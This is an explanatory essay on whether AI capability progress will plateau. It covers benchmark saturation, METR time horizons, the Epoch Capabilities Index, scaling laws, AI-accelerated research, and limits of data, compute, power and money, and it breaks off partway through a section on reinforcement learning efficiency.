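# Whether AI progress will plateau, and whether some human abilities need a paradigm shift

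## How AI progress is measured and what would count as a plateau

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that work with language, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved steadily for years on the tests that researchers set them. People disagree about whether this will go on. Some expect the gains to continue at something like their present pace. Others expect them to slow as developers run short of data, computing power or money. There are also researchers who think that present methods lack some human ability which no amount of scaling can supply. (Scaling means improving a model with more computing power, more data or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, while keeping broadly the same method.)

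People disagree about whether AI progress will plateau partly because they use the word "plateau" for several different events, and partly because most tests of AI eventually stop showing progress even if AI is still improving.

### How developers make a model

A language model starts out as a very large set of parameters with random values. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and other data, and adjusts the parameters so that the correct continuation gets a higher probability. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of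 the loss. In this example it is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better for both. Developers like loss because it changes smoothly and can be measured without exam questions, but they cannot tell from a fall of 0.1 which new tasks the model can do.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts it according to a reward for the result. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model was trained this way to improve its reasoning, and that the year's gains came largely without larger training runs. So a model can improve a good deal for reasons that have little to do with the size of its pretraining.

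Inference compute and the harness also affect a model's score after training is over. Inference compute is the computing power the model uses while it works on a problem. The harness (or scaffold) is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Changing the harness alone can significantly change a score. When METR, an organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own, moved its tests to a new software platform, it ran the same five models on the old setup and the new one. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old one.

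### Three events that go by one name

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, twenty at each of five levels of difficulty, and a model masters one more level every year. Its score rises from 20 in the first year to 100 in the fifth, then stays at 100 in years six and seven. The model is still improving at the same rate in those two years, but its score can't rise because the benchmark has no problems at levels six and seven.

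Suppose further that each level takes ten times the computing power of the level below, and that the developer uses ten times as much each year. The benchmark is saturated, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. But improvement on the common scale of levels is as fast as ever, and each tenfold increase in computing power still adds one level.

If the developer cannot afford another increase in year six and holds spending where it was, the model stays at level five. This is a plateau in the strict sense, a lasting fall in the rate at which AI capability improves, even though the method still works and another tenfold increase in spending would raise the model by one level. If the developer does spend ten times more in year six and the model does not improve, the method is exhausted. Whether capability also plateaus then depends on whether somebody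 finds a different method in time.

These cases need different evidence. Flat scores on one benchmark are enough to suspect saturation. To show a plateau, one needs a scale that extends past the top of any single test. To show that a method is exhausted, one also needs to know what went into the models.

### How common saturation is

Benchmark plateaus are quite common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks. They started from 61 technical reports and similar documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers had published since 2022, kept the benchmarks with usable public results, and filled some gaps by searching the literature.

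The study calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and the best score is close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models' scores cluster well below any ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation can end, and in their conference slides for the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles on which scores began to move again after a breakthrough in how models worked.

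The study measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the expected statistical error in that gap. A gap much smaller than the error gives an index near 1. The study counts saturation as high at 0.7 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (about 48%) reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

The 48% figure depends on a choice in the formula, as the example of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, shows. In the study's data, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The study computes the error as if the test had only √500 problems, about 22, and shrinks every test this way so that size does not dominate the result. The expected error is then 3.4 percentage points for a gap of one point, which makes R about 0.30 and the index 0.92. With all 500 problems in the formula, the error drops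 to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which falls in the study's "low" band. Yet a conventional significance test would still fail to separate the two models, and scores of 99% leave little to measure. The verdict on MATH-500 is therefore surely right, but "nearly half" is a rough figure that would change under a different convention. The index also uses the best observed score in place of a separate term for the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

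Several of the safeguards that benchmark designers rely on made no visible difference:

- Private test questions did not help, although only 8 of the 60 benchmarks had them, which makes for a thin comparison.
- Free-form answers saturated about as much as multiple choice.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, and Akhtar and colleagues put the difference down to that.

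Benchmarks with larger test sets and those curated by experts tended to be less saturated. But the benchmarks written by crowdworkers are older than the expert ones, so age may explain some of that difference. The effect of size is also partly built into the saturation index, because a larger test has a smaller expected error, which lowers the index for the same gap between models.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant on its own, though age was among the steadier predictors in a model that included all the features. A new benchmark can stop separating the best models within two years, so a flat line on it is weak evidence that AI progress has stopped elsewhere.

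### The time horizon

Researchers have built measures that should outlast single tests. The best known is METR's time horizon, which replaces the percentage score with a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a skilled person from one second to about 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes 3 seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of the others. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored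 as a success or a failure.

To these results the researchers fitted, for each model, the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve to the data gives h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with 50% probability. β controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

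With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, it completes a 240-minute task with probability 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, because the task is four times as long as the horizon. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, since p = 0.8 when 1 + t/60 = 1.25. If β were 2, the same model would complete the 240-minute task with probability 1/17, or about 6%, but its 80% horizon would be longer, at 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, was very close to the β = 1 case, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

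METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long the AI system runs. The system is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. At the horizon, its chance of success varies by task rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up.

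Time horizons also depend on who is timed. METR timed skilled people who were new to each task. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that a capable newcomer can complete in two hours.

A time horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike a percentage, but any given collection of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR can only place a model between tasks it solves and tasks it fails, and the best models were failing fewer and fewer of its tasks. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had human timings for only five of those 31. With the new collection,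 GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research and development as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### The capability index

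A capability index does without human timings. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method behind the best-known example, the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α(C − D))

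where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far above that point every model scores near 100%, and far below it near zero.

Benchmarks can be placed on one scale because some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a medium one, while model B scores 75% on the medium test and 10% on a hard one. No model has taken both the easy and hard tests, but the medium test links them. If every slope is 1 and the easy test has difficulty 0, the formula puts A at 2.2, the medium test at 3.6, B at 4.7 and the hard test at 6.9. The real calculation uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together.

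The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so the scale needs a fixed reference point. The researchers gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best available model had been gaining about 0.55 units a year when they wrote. WinoGrande alone could hardly distinguish recent models, since nearly all of them get it right, and early models would all have scored zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

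The index is limited because a single number cannot fully describe a model's capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The index also covers only what its 38 benchmarks test, and they lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model could completely lack any human ability that none of them tests without this affecting its score.

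Still, the index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Across the models that have both, the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and a one-unit gain on the index corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long. A steady gain on the index therefore means a horizon that keeps doubling. If horizons instead grew by the same number of hours each year, the index would show a slowdown, but the horizon in hours would not. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure settles which is right, because none has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. Researchers usually go by the index or the doubling time, so a plateau would be a lasting fall in the index's slope or a lasting increase in the doubling time.

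Comparing the index with the computing power used to train each model also helps to distinguish a plateau from an exhausted method. Among models that share a training recipe, Ho and colleagues expect capability to follow C = k log F + b, where F is the amount of computation in training, k is the gain from increasing it, and b rises as methods improve. Their average for k is 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 units. If more computation stopped improving a method's results, k would be near zero.

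Suppose instead that k did not fall but developers stopped adding computation. By the same estimate, progress would slow from its recent pace of 0.55 units a year to about 0.3, all of it from better methods. That would be a plateau by the definition above, but more computation could reverse it. The estimate is shaky because it is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, whose values of k range from 0.12 to 0.20. The true contribution of better methods could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

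## The case that capabilities will keep improving

The case for continued improvement is an argument from experience, and it has three premises:

1. AI capability has risen as developers used more computing power and found better methods.
2. Developers are still adding computing power and still finding better methods.
3. Nobody has seen capability stop responding to either of them.

If these are true, capability should keep rising for as long as developers keep supplying both. This conclusion is fairly modest, since a capability index that climbed at its old pace for another five years would satisfy it. It does not imply a date for human-level AI, and it does not require progress to speed up, although much of the evidence from 2026 concerns acceleration.

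### How fast the inputs are growing

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, estimates that "effective compute" rises about tenfold a year. This measure counts a method three times as efficient as if it were three times as many chips. The estimate multiplies three growth rates. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on hardware by about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance each year to about a third of the previous year's level. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to ten. Most of the efficiency gains came from many small changes, so the estimate does not assume a great discovery every year.

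By Ho and colleagues' estimate, even a tenfold rise every year would not sustain the recent pace of progress. It would add about 0.39 units a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the recent gain of 0.55. Genewein and colleagues cite a higher estimate for better methods, a factor of six a year, which would lift the predicted gain to about 0.52. But the sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' own model of the index, so the close match with the recent gain is partly circular.

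Because each tenfold increase in inputs adds the same amount of progress, the premise that inputs are "still growing" has to mean that they grow by a similar multiple every year. If a developer added the same number of chips each year, its inputs would grow but its progress would slow.

### Time horizons in 2026

METR's time horizons are the clearest sign that capabilities are still improving. METR's 20 November update added much longer tasks to a collection that had become too easy for the best models. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour.

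The horizon has also been doubling faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The new figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days. A horizon that doubles every 210 days grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 110 days grows tenfold. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of a little over two hours, well short of the eight Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect by then, but the doubling time was still shorter than in 2024.

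Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes a doubling every 4.2 months, slower than the trend of one every 3.6. METR changed its set of tasks during that time, which may explain the difference. Even a doubling every 4.2 months is slightly faster than Greenblatt's figure for 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the doubling time, allowing for errors in the human timings, such as failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

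If METR had recorded half the true time for every task, every horizon would really be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task difficulty would change the doubling time. For instance, METR may have timed stronger people on its harder tasks. Those tasks would then take an ordinary skilled person longer than METR recorded, and the real trend would be steeper. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

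The trend covers work that a computer can grade. Models do worse when METR tests their judgment. For example, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A line that bends upward on a chart may reflect a real acceleration or just a run of good releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, is an attempt to tell them apart. The researchers took four measures of capability:

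- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

They fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

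A more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the releases up to a certain date, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then moved the date forward by one release and repeated this. A curve that had only fitted the noise would tend to predict badly.

On the first three measures, the single straight line did worse, and the pair of lines did best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other upward-bending curves forecast nearly as well, so the future rate can't yet be determined from the data. A pair of lines implies a faster but steady pace from now on, while a hyperbola implies runaway acceleration.

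A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best, showing no acceleration. Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained them for that setting. The second is that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change in the trend with much confidence.

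This exception deserves more weight than a count of three to one suggests. The three measures that sped up all rely on mathematics and programming, so they are not independent confirmations. WeirdML is also a programming test, so subject matter alone can't explain why it differs. If the explanation from training is right, the acceleration is specific to the conditions that developers trained for, and we shouldn't assume it elsewhere. But scores on WeirdML kept rising at their old rate, so even this exception supports the modest claim that capabilities will keep improving.

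### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Any single method may stop producing gains, but people who expect continued progress argue that when one source of gains weakened, another replaced it. The first source was pretraining on more text with more computing power. From late 2024, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems added a second, which probably accounts for much of the jump and the steeper line in Epoch AI's data. AI systems now also do part of the research that improves AI.

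Late in 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and intelligence* and Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* reported how well successive generations of the companies' models predict unseen data, which helps to check the first part of this history. The companies disclosed these figures during a debate about limiting how fast AI advances and whether pretraining loss could be used to measure that pace. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pretraining therefore seems to have still been producing gains, and reinforcement learning seems to have added to it more than replaced it.

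OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the published scale of the Epoch index, as their size suggests, the 22-point gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150. Anyone who tracked only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made almost no progress between the two models.

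If two models with equal loss can differ substantially in capability, a flat loss curve would not establish that capability has plateaued. For the same reason, optimists can't reliably predict next year's capability from a forecast of next year's loss.

Anthropic objected to a limit on pretraining partly because developers would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning, or would use the time to find better ways of training. Although this was an argument about policy, it shows that people who build these systems expect a developer blocked on one route to find gains on another. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

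A new training method can also bring rapid gains at first because it starts with a small share of computation and can be scaled up quickly. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's training computation, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, so reinforcement learning can then grow little faster than training computation as a whole. Part of the steep trend for reasoning models may therefore reflect this temporary scale-up, which would end even if the method worked as well as ever.

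### AI help with AI research

If AI systems speed up the search for better methods, they could make up for such a slowdown. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 people, and Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code.

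One estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR more cautiously judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate includes models that the public has not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest models, was 1.7.

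METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) report. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times that rate without AI. METR stresses that the share is very uncertain and that other causes probably contributed substantially in late 2025.

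Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and still direct the work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, those with access to the best internal model put themselves at about 12 times their unaided productivity. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the company's. (A researcher who writes code twelve times as fast still has to wait for the experiment to finish.)

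The amount of code being written is somewhat firmer evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

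The 1.9 can also be read another way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of notes on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump from a larger model does not repeat unless the company builds an even larger one, so only the slope, which is still well above the old one, is useful for forecasting next year.

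Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could guide other developers. METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

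OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some evidence from a second company. It estimates the share of OpenAI's internal research tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October 2026, this share rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

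METR's formula can convert these rates into rough time horizons. With β set to 1 and a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, both March figures give a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the October figures give 2.4 and 3 hours. At that rate, the horizon doubles every four or five months. Agents at OpenAI are still far below the 27 hours that METR measured on checkable tasks, but their horizon on real research work seems to be growing almost as fast. This is a rough calculation from only two dates, and the task lengths are OpenAI's own estimates.

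### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, was persuaded by a version of this argument in November 2026. Earlier that year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where it has since settled several famous open problems. In the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel infers that AI research will see the same rapid progress.

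Some AI research resembles mathematics in that a computer can check the results. It can test whether a new training method lowers the loss or makes a program run faster, and developers can train models on problems of that kind. Other parts of AI research are harder to check. Newsroom America gives the choice of a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to use for reinforcement learning, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Unlike proofs, AI experiments also require large amounts of computing power. The record in mathematics is good evidence that models can do original work in a checkable field, but weaker evidence that they can take over the whole of AI research.

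In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi lists Patel among several people who revised their forecasts in the weeks around METR's assessment, and fairly complains that they could have done so months earlier based on what the companies were already saying. Patel and the others were largely reacting to the same few facts, so their agreement provides little additional evidence.

### Whether the past relation will hold

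The weakest premise is that capability will keep responding to inputs as it has so far. This assumes that no limit lies just ahead, and the direct evidence for that is thin. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion. It also looked at only one company, and its measure favours tasks that are easy to check.

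The historical argument does not close the gap. It rests on two successions, from pretraining to reinforcement learning and from there to AI-assisted research, and people picked them out after they had happened. Two cases are a short record on which to base a rule that something will always turn up. AI-assisted research is also a different sort of thing from the other two. It speeds up the search for better methods, but it cannot supply improvements that are not there to find. If present methods have a ceiling, AI help would bring developers to it sooner. (It might also bring them sooner to whatever replaces those methods.)

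Still, recent evidence from Anthropic supports the premise. METR found about twice the old pace of progress there, without faster growth in training computation. METR explains that such a marked acceleration would have been surprising in advance, because research tends to show diminishing returns and progress has depended on growth in computing power. According to the blogger thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone who believed that returns were already falling steeply should have predicted a slowdown, or at best a steady pace that required ever faster growth in computation. One year at one company cannot refute diminishing returns, but it shows that they were not strong enough to dominate in 2026.

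The argument supports forecasts for the next year better than forecasts for the next decade. Genewein and colleagues think present trends could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would mean about a thousand times as much effective compute as today. But they think present methods may equally run into their natural limits by then. To keep up the trend for another year or so, developers need only one more tenfold increase, much of it from hardware and methods already on the way. Ten more years would require ten such increases in a row, or a factor of ten billion.

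Progress would not stop at once if that pace slowed. If hardware spending stopped growing but chips and methods kept improving at their usual rates, effective compute would still rise by a factor of 4.5 a year, or 9 on the higher estimate of how fast methods improve. The capability index would climb at 60 to 70% of the rate expected if spending kept growing. That would be a plateau, though models would still get better every year. This assumes that researchers could keep finding better methods just as quickly without a growing budget for experiments.

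## The case that progress will slow as data, computing power and money run short

People who expect a slowdown can accept almost all of the case for continued progress. They agree that more computing power still makes models better, but they doubt that developers can keep getting enough of what they need. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes computing power, for training and for inference, as what fundamentally allows AI capabilities to advance. If each step of progress takes ten times as much of every input as the last, developers will need ever larger shares of the world's finite text, electricity and money.

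### What the scaling law implies

Researchers describe how pretraining loss depends on computing power with a scaling law:

L = E + A/C^α

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large C becomes, because nobody can say for certain how a sentence will continue. A/C^α is the reducible loss, which more computing power can lower. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from training runs of different sizes.

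To halve the reducible loss, a developer must multiply C by 2^(1/α). With α = 0.05, this is 2^20, or about a million. Each tenfold increase removes only 11% of the remaining reducible loss. If effective compute rises tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, halving the loss takes six years. This estimate is very sensitive to α, though. With α = 0.15, halving the loss requires only a hundredfold increase, which takes two years.

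Developers may not need to halve the loss, so they may not need a millionfold increase in resources. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, only a sixth lower than GPT-4's.

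Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. So a developer can use the scaling law to estimate the cost of the next reduction in loss, but not how useful the resulting abilities will be.

### The stock of human text

Computing power is of little use in pretraining without text to train on. To use it efficiently, developers enlarge the model and the dataset together. The text they need grows with roughly the square root of the computation, so a run with a hundred times the computation needs about ten times the text. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world had about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text written by humans, and that developers would probably exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

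A panel of 12 experts reached a similar view in November 2026. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) convenes such a panel every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the best models costs too much. The panel thinks future gains will come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. Progress could therefore continue at the same speed even if its source changes as the panel forecasts.

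Stanford's other regular survey of the field, the AI Index, gives less cause for concern. According to BestHub's summary, *2026 AI Index*, data will not run short in the near term, partly because of synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that synthetic data still does not replace real data in pretraining. But a mixture of the two can make training five to ten times faster, and works best for small models and for specialised uses such as writing code.

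Developers can also choose their training text more carefully by removing duplicates and keeping the best samples. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly available model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This is good evidence that much of the text in a typical training run is wasted, but weaker evidence about the best models, because matching a known result is easier than surpassing it.

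OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models provide a more direct test. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. Up to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, so the people who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were largely right. From February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power.

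If OpenAI had run out of useful text, its loss should not have fallen faster. However, these losses are for code, one of the areas where synthetic data works best, so OpenAI could still be short of other kinds of text, such as good history books.

### Chips, electricity and finance

So far, developers have been able to get chips. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. The total computing power of shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

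These rates can't last very long. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $2.5 trillion, roughly the size of Italy's economy. Even if money were unlimited, the supply of chips would limit growth. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so a company whose own computing power grows fourfold is taking a larger share of the world's chips every year. If it started with a tenth of them, it would have them all in a little over five years. After that it could grow only as fast as the industry.

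The industry depends on electricity and a very small number of factories. BestHub notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the leading AI chips. Virtual Uncle, a website that also summarises the AI Index, puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about New York State's peak demand. If this grew 2.6-fold a year, it would pass 500 gigawatts in three years, about the average power use of the whole United States. New chips do more computation per watt, so the real requirement would be smaller, but efficiency would have to improve very fast to solve the problem.

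Investors may stop funding AI before electricity runs short. The AI100 panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way". It says investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms, but the economic effect does not show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about how companies would finance AI, what they would earn from it, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

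Constantin reports that voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that month, which gave investors a reason to worry about construction. One town's refusal mostly sends the developer to another town, adding delay and expense. Refusals would seriously limit computing power only if nearly all the places with spare electricity and good connections refused, and 41 measures are too few to show that.

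A fall in share prices also doesn't by itself reduce anyone's computing power. It raises the cost of new funding, which would affect the data centres that developers open a year or two later. Epoch AI's spending figures end in September, so they can't show any effect of the sell-off. METR expected no major bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this. The case that a lack of money will slow progress is mostly about 2028 and after, and it is strong for that period.

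### Why reinforcement learning may run out sooner

Reinforcement learning produced much of the progress of 2024 and 2025, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that this was a one-time gain. His paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can gain from the same amount of computation in pre-training and in reinforcement learning.

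In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. To pick out one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Late in training the model can already guess most of what is coming, but each token still provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning on a checkable task, the model writes out a long attempt and then receives a single mark, pass or fail. If the model passes with probability p, the mark carries

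H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is exactly 1 bit when p is one half and less for any other value. At p = 0.9 it is 0.47 bits and at p = 0.99 only 0.08, because a mark that the model could have predicted teaches it little.

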